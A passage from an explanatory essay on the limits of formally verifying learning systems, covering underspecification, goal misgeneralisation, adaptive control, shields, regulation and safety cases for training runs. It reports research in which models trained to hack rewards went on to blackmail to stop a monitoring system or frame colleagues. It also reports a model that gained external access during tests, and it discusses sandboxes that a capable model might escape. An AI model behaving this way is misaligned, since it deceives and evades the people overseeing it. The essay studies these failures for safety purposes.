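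Engineers can test the combined proof with the method that exposed the flaw in IronFleet's specification. They could replace the detector with one that always reports a clear road, then try again to prove that the car stops in time. If the proof still succeeds for roads where the car depends on its camera, it cannot have used the detector's guarantee, and something in the specification or the model is wrong.

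A counterexample that engineers can replay on the real system, like Bak and Tran's near-collisions, shows that the answer is no. The answer can be yes only if every row of the list has support that people are willing to rely on. When the carmaker retrains the detector, engineers have to renew the support for the rows about it, but the proof about the brakes remains valid.

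## Does correct optimisation determine what is learned?

Suppose a carmaker has proved its learning code correct and also has a theorem that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Nobody has such a theorem for Adam on a typical neural network. Even with one, many models can share that lowest loss and still behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. The model that training returns depends on other parts of the procedure, such as the starting values of the parameters.

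### Two inputs that always agree

A toy detector with two inputs is enough to show this. The first input, x₁, is 1 if the image contains the shape of a vehicle and −1 if it doesn't. The second, x₂, is 1 if there is a dark shadow on the road and −1 if there isn't. The engineers took all their training photographs in bright sun on an open road, so every vehicle had a shadow and nothing else did. The two inputs are therefore always equal. The right output is 1 for an obstacle and −1 for clear road, so it equals either input. The detector computes

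f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and its squared error is the same on every training photograph:

L(w) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever the two weights add up to 1. On an overcast day the detector meets a vehicle without a shadow, which is the input (1, −1), and its output is w₁ − w₂:

| Weights | Training loss | Output at (1, −1) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | obstacle |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | clear road |
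| (½, ½) | 0 | 0 | undecided |

Any other output c is possible too, because the weights ((1 + c)/2, (1 − c)/2) have zero loss and return c. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because all these detectors give the same answers on them. For the same reason, a bound on generalisation to photographs from the same source holds equally for the good detector and the dangerous one.

Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular pair of weights. Both components of the gradient are 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so every step adds the same amount to both weights and their difference never changes. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go to (0.2, 0.2), (0.32, 0.32) and (0.392, 0.392), approaching (½, ½). Starting from (0.6, 0), the same code approaches (0.8, 0.2), and the detector outputs 0.6 for the vehicle without a shadow.

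*Direction Matters* (2020) explains that when a linear regression problem has many solutions, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate finds the one closest to its starting point. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) adds that a suitable starting point can lead to any chosen solution.

The choice of units also affects what is learned, even though it adds no information about vehicles or shadows. If the engineers record the shadow as 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1, every step from zero moves w₂ twice as far as w₁, and training approaches (0.2, 0.4). For the vehicle without a shadow, the output is now 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which means "clear road". *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) works out the effects of a whole class of such changes in how a model's parameters are written.

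In this example we can prove what the detector learns, but the theorem depends on the starting weights and the units as well as the loss. Such theorems are much harder to find for networks with several layers. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes what was known at the time about matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to a two-layer network without nonlinear operations. Researchers had conjectured which solution gradient descent finds, but only for infinitely small starting values and steps.

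### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Real networks have many more parameters than the toy detector, and so more freedom of this kind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same code and the same photographs. Only the random seed differed, which is the number that fixes the random choices in training. They did something similar with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from a much bigger collection. Then they tested the copies on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

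| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's score on standard images also poorly predicted its score on the altered images. Although two ResNet copies had nearly the same accuracy on the standard images, they typically disagreed on 16% of them and on 51% of the images from ObjectNet.

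The same paper reports similar results for models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data. In another test, 100 versions of the language model BERT rated how similar two sentences were, and all their ratings agreed well with human ratings. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

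Underspecification can occur even when the model has the right form. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second, so the forecast depends on where the fitting program started.

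### The right reward and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, the ambiguity can affect everything a program does, whereas misclassifying a photograph produces only one wrong answer. The program may be highly skilled at pursuing the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin brought a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training.

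Another of their experiments is almost exactly the two-input example. They trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward was equally consistent with following the colour or the shape, so it doesn't explain why the program followed the colour.

Parts of one trained system can learn different goals. The CoinRun program had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave the highest value to places next to the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it reached the wall.

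In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further cases in which the feedback during training was correct. In one game, a program earned points by collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, so it collected fewer apples. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this.

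The ambiguity can arise without an optimiser. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer prompts for each missing value before answering. They did not change the model's parameters. Given 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The ten dialogues are consistent with both a program that prompts only for missing values and one that always prompts at least once.

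These demonstrations are small, and the researchers designed most of the environments to produce the effect. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the program missed it much less often. But to make that change, they had to know which two goals to separate.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Language models have since shown a more surprising form of the problem. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions for each field,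 with correct and incorrect answers, and tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, most of them on other subjects.

Models trained on incorrect advice in any of the fields often gave malicious, illegal or unethical answers, while models trained on correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The training data do not rule this out, because a model that gives bad advice only about cars can have the same loss on questions about cars as one that behaves maliciously on every subject.

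The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. A reward, which is a single number, holds far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training activates something the model already contains. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

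Later work supports the idea that the cause lies partly in earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned open models by strengthening single features. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant internal directions were present before any fine-tuning. These documents are not part of the loss on 6,000 questions about cars, yet they affect which low-loss model the optimiser reaches.

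### Misbehaviour learned from reward hacking

The fine-tuning experiments used deliberately wrong answers. Since late 2025, researchers have studied a more ordinary source of misbehaviour, reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that models that learned to hack the company's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

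Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently replicated the result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and the instructions included hints about how to cheat. They then measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and two longer scenarios. In one scenario, the model can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system.

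The researchers compared three ways of training, all of which produced models that hacked almost every time:

- Without any countermeasure, the five runs had misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36.
- With an added instruction that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.
- With prior training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable, the four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

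The problems and the rule for awarding reward were the same each time, so a proof that the optimiser had maximised the reward would have applied equally to the models that misbehaved elsewhere and to those that did not.

After reading the documents, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view under challenge, but it became more misaligned than the models without any countermeasure. An engineer might have wrongly predicted from these answers that it would behave like the models with the added instruction. In a separate experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, and the trained model did what the documents suggested. They think documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, but they tested only one model and one set of tasks.

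Results from other models are less consistent. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models from two families. The models learned to hack in most of the set-ups, but their wider misbehaviour varied. In one scenario, a model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in the random seed, framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, the institute's researchers also found no measurable benefit from telling models that hacking was acceptable.

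The starting model matters as well. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two families of models on similar examples of cheating. Afterwards, the Qwen models cheated more in new ways only when explicitly asked to, while the GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

### Three causes of the same failure

When a trained model misbehaves, the learning code may contain an error, the loss may state the wrong aim, or the loss may be right but leave several solutions. The detector for vehicles and shadows can fail in all three ways:

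| Cause | Example | Does a proof of the learning code exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The program always returns zero as the gradient for w₁ | Yes |
| Wrong aim | The photographs include overcast days, but people labelled shadows instead of vehicles | No |
| Several solutions | The labels are right, but all the photographs are from sunny days | No |

The coding error is easy to miss because the loss still falls to zero, as it should. Starting from zero, w₁ stays at 0 and w₂ rises to 1, so the detector relies entirely on shadows. If the program instead lost the gradient for w₂, training would end at (1, 0), the best detector. A wrong gradient can therefore change which solution training finds even when the loss falls to zero as expected. This is a better argument for proving the code correct than defenders of such proofs usually give.

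Engineers can tell the other two causes apart by comparing the training loss of the model they got with that of the model they wanted. If the aim is wrong, the unwanted model has a lower loss. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse in training. If there are several solutions, the wanted model does just as well on the training data. Langosco and colleagues add that a program with a badly chosen reward still scores highly when it misbehaves, while the CoinRun program scored poorly as soon as the coin moved.

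Reward hacking involves both problems. Passing tests is the wrong objective because the developers want working programs, and a model that cheats earns more reward than an honest one. Training did not reward blackmail, so a model that only cheats on tests can earn the same reward as one that also blackmails people, and a better optimiser would not favour either.

### What a proof of the code contributes

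People who verify learning code can accept all this and still argue, as Selsam and colleagues did for Certigrad, that excluding one cause makes the others easier to find. That is true, but how much it helps depends on how often coding errors are to blame. If they cause one such failure in 20, a proof saves engineers from searching the code in the other 19 cases, but they still have to find the cause. No one has measured this proportion. The CoinRun researchers also identified their cause without a proof. They moved the coin in a few training levels and saw the behaviour change, which would be surprising if the gradients had been at fault.

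A proof that the gradients are correct also covers only a small part of what can go wrong in a training run. Golechha and colleagues got their most extreme examples of misbehaviour when they combined two set-ups because of a configuration mistake. Every gradient in those runs may have been correct. A specification of the training run could have caught the mistake if it had listed the intended documents and instructions.

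### What would make behaviour predictable enough to specify

Removing the ambiguity from the data can settle what a model learns. A single overcast photograph, with the input (1, −1) and the label "obstacle", adds the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 1, this leaves only the weights (1, 0), so correct optimisation then determines what the detector learns. For a large network, however, nobody can list all the pairs of features that might need separating.

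The alternative is to predict which solution the procedure will reach, and there are promising signs that this can be done. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect misalignment from the toxic persona feature before it appeared in the model's answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss, so the outcome may depend less on such details than the differences between seeds suggest.

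To support a specification, researchers would have to state a prediction before training, for example that the CoinRun program will collect the coin in at least 95% of levels, wherever the coin is placed. They would then do many new training runs and count how many meet the prediction. If all five of five runs meet it, we can be 95% confident only that more than about 55% of future runs would. Raising that 55% to 95% would take 59 successful runs in a row. The recent studies of reward hacking used between two and five runs for each condition, which is understandable given the cost.

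The prediction would also have to hold for different starting models, because the Qwen and GPT-OSS families responded differently to similar training. It would also have to be about a property that people can measure reliably. In most of the experiments on language models, another language model judged whether an answer was misaligned, so even a perfect prediction would be about that model's judgements. For now, engineers have to test each trained model for the behaviour they need, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, and test again whenever they retrain with a new seed.

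## Can a system that goes on learning be specified in advance?

An online learner has no pause between training and use in which to test each new model. Van Wesel and Goodloe illustrate the problem in their NASA report with an automatic gearbox whose control program learns when to shift. The program takes the car's speed, the engine speed and the current gear as inputs, and it can shift up, shift down or do nothing. It receives a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, which is smaller the longer this takes, and a penalty for any action that would break the gearbox. It uses Q-learning to update a table of each action's estimated value.

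If engineers stop a gear-shifting program from learning before they sell the car, ordinary verification works. The program will always make the same choice for a given road speed, engine speed and gear, so a tool can check its table to confirm that it never shifts down in first gear. Van Wesel and Goodloe cite engineers who had verified a frozen neural network and proposed it as a replacement for large lookup tables in aircraft fuel gauges.

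If a gearbox keeps learning on the road, engineers could try to specify the learner itself. Van Wesel and Goodloe quote an informal attempt by the computer scientist Percy Liang, in which the input is training data and the output is a list of weights with an estimated accuracy. They find it unclear how to formalize even this. Engineers could require the table to converge, and Q-learning has been proved to do so, but only in surroundings that stay the same. A gearbox wears and its owner may move to the mountains, so the best table changes. Van Wesel and Goodloe add that engineers could monitor the total reward for signs that learning has gone wrong, but a healthy adjustment to new conditions might trigger a false alarm.

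### Learners that influence their own data

An online learner breaks the assumption of independent data behind generalisation bounds, because its choices determine which examples it sees next.

Suppose a program is learning which gear to drive in. Fourth gear always earns 5 points, while fifth earns 10 on flat ground and 2 on a hill. Hills and flat ground are equally common, so fifth gear earns 6 on average and is the better choice. The program cannot measure slopes. It tries each gear once and from then on picks the one with the higher estimate. Half the time, it tries fifth gear on a hill, estimates its value at 2, and stays in fourth gear for good. More driving won't correct the mistake, because the program no longer collects any data about fifth gear.

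The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an action at random. The NASA gearbox takes its best known action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the program makes one decision per second, each of the three actions comes up at random about once in 30 seconds. In first gear, one of those actions is shifting down. Even if the table is safe, in that its best action in first gear is never a downshift, the program will still attempt one about twice a minute.

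Van Wesel and Goodloe see an inherent conflict in reinforcement learning. A safe machine should behave predictably, but limiting its exploration to make it predictable could severely limit what it learns.

### A learning rule with a proof

Some learning systems do have a complete specification. Control engineers have worked since the 1950s on adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while they run a machine. Let x be the machine's deviation from its target and x′ the rate at which the deviation changes. A simple machine obeys

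x′ = ax + u

where u is the controller's push and a is a number that nobody knows. If a is positive, the deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, so u = −kx. Any gain k above a would bring the machine back to its target, but the controller doesn't know a, so it learns the gain by the rule

k′ = γx²

where γ is a positive learning rate. The gain rises for as long as any deviation remains.

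To prove that this works, define

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

The rate of change of V is

V′ = xx′ + (k − a − 1)k′/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²

V therefore never rises, so neither x nor k can grow beyond a limit fixed by their starting values. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite. Since x changes smoothly and at a limited rate, it must approach 0. The argument holds for every a and every starting point. V contains the unknown a, but only the proof uses V, so the controller can run without the value of a.

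With a = 1, γ = 1 and k = 0, a deviation of 1 first grows to about 1.41 and then shrinks to zero, while the gain settles at 2.41. If the deviation starts at 2, the gain settles at 3.24. What the controller learns depends on where it started, as it did for the detector with two weights. This is not a problem here because the specification constrains the deviation but not the gain.

### The effect of a steady disturbance

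The proof assumes that nothing else pushes the machine. Add a constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind:

x′ = ax + u + d

The same calculation now gives V′ = −x² + dx, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d. The proof no longer prevents V from rising, and in fact it does rise. Once k exceeds a, the deviation settles near d/(k − a). It never reaches zero, so the gain keeps growing at the rate γd²/(k − a)², which leads to

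(k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t

With a, γ and d all equal to 1, the gain is about 8 and the deviation is about 0.15 after 100 seconds. After 10,000 seconds, the gain is about 32 and the deviation is 0.03. An engineer who watched only the deviation would think the controller was still improving.

A high gain does no harm in this equation, but a real machine takes time to respond to a push. Suppose each push passes through two stages, such as a valve and a motor, that each lag by a tenth of a second. A standard stability test shows that the machine starts to swing out of control once k exceeds about 16. The gain reaches that level in about 20 minutes. If the disturbance is a tenth as strong, the gain takes 100 times as long to get there, or more than 32 hours, so a day of successful testing would not reveal the fault.

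*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that a wide class of adaptive controllers had this weakness. Theorists had proved these controllers stable in the late 1970s, but the proofs assumed that engineers knew the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages between an input and its effect on the machine's output.

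Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine whose response is dominated by one slow mode, with two faster modes that the controller's design left out. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the feedback. They gave the controller a constant command of 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the machine's output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the controller became unstable. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and their equations imply that the machine tolerates one of up to about 17 in magnitude.

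An oscillating disturbance can push the gain further one way than the other, because the learning rule multiplies two signals that both contain the oscillation. The square of a sine wave is never negative and averages ½, so unless the two signals are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, their product has a nonzero average and the gain drifts steadily in one direction. A constant disturbance also destabilised the simulated machine, though it had to be larger to do so in a similar time. Rohrs and colleagues stress that instability comes "no matter how small the disturbance", provided it lasts. As in the simple example, the time it takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

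They also found that instability developed faster when the command oscillated at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforced the error. At 8 radians per second, the lag was smaller and they saw no instability.

The 1983 report concludes that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. Engineers always leave some fast dynamics out of their model, and they cannot isolate a machine from every disturbance, such as mains hum. The stability theorems were correct, but they relied on a model of the environment that left out both.

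#### Repairs to adaptive controllers

Other control engineers thought this verdict too harsh. They replied that a constant command carries too little information to determine two parameters, so the parameters can drift along a line of settings that fit equally well, like the two weights of the detector for vehicles and shadows. A command that varies enough, and at the right frequencies, prevents this drift. When the normal commands are too uniform, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting until better data arrive. Test signals are a form of exploration, so they bring back some of the unpredictability that troubled van Wesel and Goodloe.

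Another repair is to limit the gain. If the controller in the simple example may never raise k above 10, k stays well below the value at which the machine starts to swing. The deviation then settles near 1/9 instead of shrinking towards 0, so the specification is weaker. The designers also need more knowledge, because they have to be sure that a is well below 10 and that the machine tolerates a gain of 10.

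Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved that a refined version of such a limit makes a controller robust to unmodelled dynamics in linear machines whose complete state it can measure. According to *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers laid the foundations of robust adaptive control in the early 1980s, but safety margins that engineers could calculate and use remained an open problem long afterwards. Newer adaptive controllers have also kept a small unmanned aircraft stable in flight tests where researchers deliberately added unmodelled dynamics.

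Adaptive control shows that people can specify a learning system in advance if they can write down how the machine responds and how large the disturbances may be. Researchers took decades to obtain usable guarantees even for linear machines with a few adjustable parameters. An online learner that works from camera images has millions of parameters, and there is no equation for how the machine responds.

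The loss is the natural counterpart to V for gradient descent on fixed data. In the limit of very small steps, it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. In online learning, however, each new batch changes the loss function, and a step that lowers the loss on today's roads may raise it on tomorrow's. So nobody can show that V keeps falling if its definition depends on data that do not yet exist.

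### A fixed limit on actions

Engineers can also leave the learner unspecified and prove something about the program around it. This program, called a shield, sits between the learner and the machine and blocks any action outside a permitted set. (A monitor checks the same rules but may only raise an alarm or hand over to a backup controller.) The proof covers the shield and the machine but assumes nothing about what the learner will request, so it stays valid after every update, even if the learner's gradient routine is faulty.

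For the gearbox, van Wesel and Goodloe propose intercepting each action, checking whether it is legal in the current state, and making the learner choose again if it isn't. This prevents random downshifts in first gear while still letting the learner explore any legal action. They note that it also makes the learner and the checking program much more dependent on each other.

Some rules require the shield to remember earlier actions. For example, the gearbox should not shift too quickly, which van Wesel and Goodloe express as a minimum number of steps between any two shifts. The shield can enforce this by counting the steps since the last shift.

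Rules that are harmless separately can together leave the shield with no legal action. Suppose that three steps must pass between shifts and that the engine must stay below 6,000 revolutions per minute. On a steep descent, the program shifts down, which takes the engine to 5,600, and the engine then gains 200 with each step. It reaches the limit before the program may shift up again. A shield that checks only the current state would allow the downshift. To prevent the violation, it has to look ahead, which requires a model of how the engine responds.

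Van Wesel and Goodloe acknowledge that such a model may not exist. The program could learn one alongside the table, and engineers could then check a weaker requirement, for example that the chance of exceeding 6,000 revolutions is at most 1 in 100,000. But this would rely heavily on the car being driven in conditions like those of training, and any proof about the shield would depend on the learned model.

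#### What a shield costs

A shield restricts the learner in safe situations as well as dangerous ones, because it must allow for the worst conditions its model permits. In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 35 metres to stop on a dry road and 60 on a wet one. A shield that cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones must always brake 60 metres from the obstacle. On dry roads, however much the learner learns, it loses 25 metres in which it could have slowed more gently or steered around the obstacle.

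The shield also affects what the program learns. The gearbox learned to avoid destructive shifts because it lost points for them. If a shield silently replaces each one with a harmless shift, the program may never learn that the original shift was bad, and it will be more dangerous if someone later removes the shield. The convergence theorem for Q-learning also needs amending, because it requires the program to keep trying every action in every state, and the shield blocks some of them. With a shield, the theorem can at best establish that the program finds the best behaviour among the permitted actions.

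The approach works for decisions but not for perception. Van Wesel and Goodloe consider it easy to check a reinforcement learner during use if it has a short list of possible actions, because a rule about actions applies to any program that chooses them. An online classifier is extremely difficult to check because the correct answer is usually unavailable at the time. A shield can work out whether a car must brake for an obstacle 40 metres away, but it needs a second source of information, such as radar, to check whether the detector was right to report a clear road.

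Engineers could instead monitor whether the car is still in conditions its designers assumed. If its gearbox is approved for slopes up to 20%, an accelerometer can detect when the car is on a steeper one. A more general check would compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm when the input is too different. Van Wesel and Goodloe think this check works poorly for online learners because such systems have no fixed set of training data.

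### A new proof for every version

A system could also prove again that it meets its specification each time it learns something. Van Wesel and Goodloe give an argument by induction for this. If the specification holds when learning begins, and every change keeps it true, it still holds after any number of changes.

The gearbox is an ideal case. Its table uses whole metres per second and steps of 500 revolutions. For speeds up to 30 metres per second and engine speeds between 1,000 and 6,000, there are

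31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states

and 5,115 combinations of state and action. One step of Q-learning changes one of these entries, so the verifier only has to look at one state to see whether the best action there is still legal. It could do this in far less time than the gearbox takes to shift. Van Wesel and Goodloe did not measure the costs, but for a table of this size they would be negligible.

Neural networks lose this advantage because each parameter influences the output for many inputs, so a single update can change the network's answers anywhere. A verifier that doesn't reuse its earlier work then has to start again. For the small ACAS Xu networks, the best current tool checks many of the simple properties in about two seconds, but Bak and Tran's closed-loop proof took 32 minutes. If such a network updated itself once a second, it would go through about 1,900 more versions before the proof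 for the first one was finished.

The machine would therefore keep running an older, verified version while the verifier worked on a newer one. If the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time, the machine would discard the update. This scheme could work for nightly updates, but a controller that has to adapt to a damaged wing within seconds could not wait for the proof.

#### Changing versions during a manoeuvre

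Even if every version is safe, changing from one to another may not be. Suppose an aircraft meets an obstacle straight ahead and must turn in one direction for ten seconds to clear it. Version A always turns left and version B always turns right. A verifier can prove that each is safe when used from the moment the obstacle appears. If the system replaces A with B after five seconds, the aircraft turns back towards the obstacle and may hit it.

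The induction argument is still correct, but only for properties of a single decision, such as never shifting down in first gear. For properties of whole manoeuvres, the proof about B also has to cover every position in which A might hand over. Engineers could avoid this extra work by allowing changes only when the aircraft is parked, which also gives the verifier more time.

### Forbidding changes or approving them in advance

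Regulators have mostly avoided the problem by controlling when a system may change. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists configuration control (keeping track of exactly which version is in use) among the requirements for AI assurance and notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and shifts in the data once a system is in service. These measures suit a model that changes in recorded steps, but the paper does not discuss a model that goes on learning in flight.

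EASA's detailed rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It applies only to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

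In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. It accepted comments until 12 August. A manufacturer can use reinforcement learning to train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it before the first flight, so including the method does not by itself mean accepting online learning.

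The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for some changes before they make them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

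For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds fractures in X-ray images might plan to retrain it for new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set. A change that made the program diagnose tumours would fall outside the plan. In effect, the manufacturer specifies which updates are acceptable without having to predict what the program will learn from future data.

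The wording of the condition matters a great deal when there are many updates. If the plan only required each version to be at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, 50 successive updates could lower the detection rate by 5 points without ever breaking the rule. A fixed minimum prevents this. Chance also plays a larger part as the tests accumulate. Suppose that the test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable versions. By the time the manufacturer has tested 14 such versions, the probability that at least one has passed is

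1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

A plan for frequent updates therefore needs stricter tests than a plan for a single update. It also needs fresh test data, because a manufacturer who keeps adjusting the program until it passes the same test will end up fitting it to that test.

This approach slows learning. A device that may change only through planned and tested updates cannot adapt to a patient within minutes. This matters little for a fracture detector, but a controller for a damaged aircraft would lose most of the benefit of learning.

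### Safety cases for training runs

Developers face this problem even if they freeze a model before release. A model trained by reinforcement learning is an online learner until training stops, because its actions influence its next data and every update changes what it will do. If it can run programs or reach a network during training, a mistake can have consequences outside the training run. Models have already acted outside their intended limits during training.

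In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case can include test results and expert judgement as well as proofs, so it can cover matters that nobody knows how to formalise. In 2017 Van Wesel and Goodloe called for AI and safety researchers to work together to make safety cases for learning systems possible. A case for a training run differs from the usual kind because it has to justify starting the run before anyone has seen the resulting model.

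Such a case would probably rely heavily on fixed limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. In response, the company tightened its sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs), network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A rule such as "no connection to any address outside this list" is easy to state formally, and it applies to every version of the model, whatever it has learned.

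The proof would still depend on a description of the sandbox, and a capable model might find a route that the description omits. Steinhardt expected this weakness in even the simplest contracts. Training may also reward a model for finding the dynamics that engineers left out, a problem that doesn't arise with the wind in the adaptive control example.

Developers can test the model at intervals and stop the run if it fails. But if they test after every 1,000 updates, 999 versions act in between without a test. The safety case then needs a reason to believe either that the sandbox would contain all of those versions or that the model cannot gain a dangerous ability within 1,000 updates. Convergence theorems do not rule out such a gain, because they concern the loss or the parameters, and a small change in either can accompany a large change in what the model can do. The sandbox therefore has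 to be strong enough to contain the most capable model that the developers think the run could produce, and no proof assistant can check that forecast.
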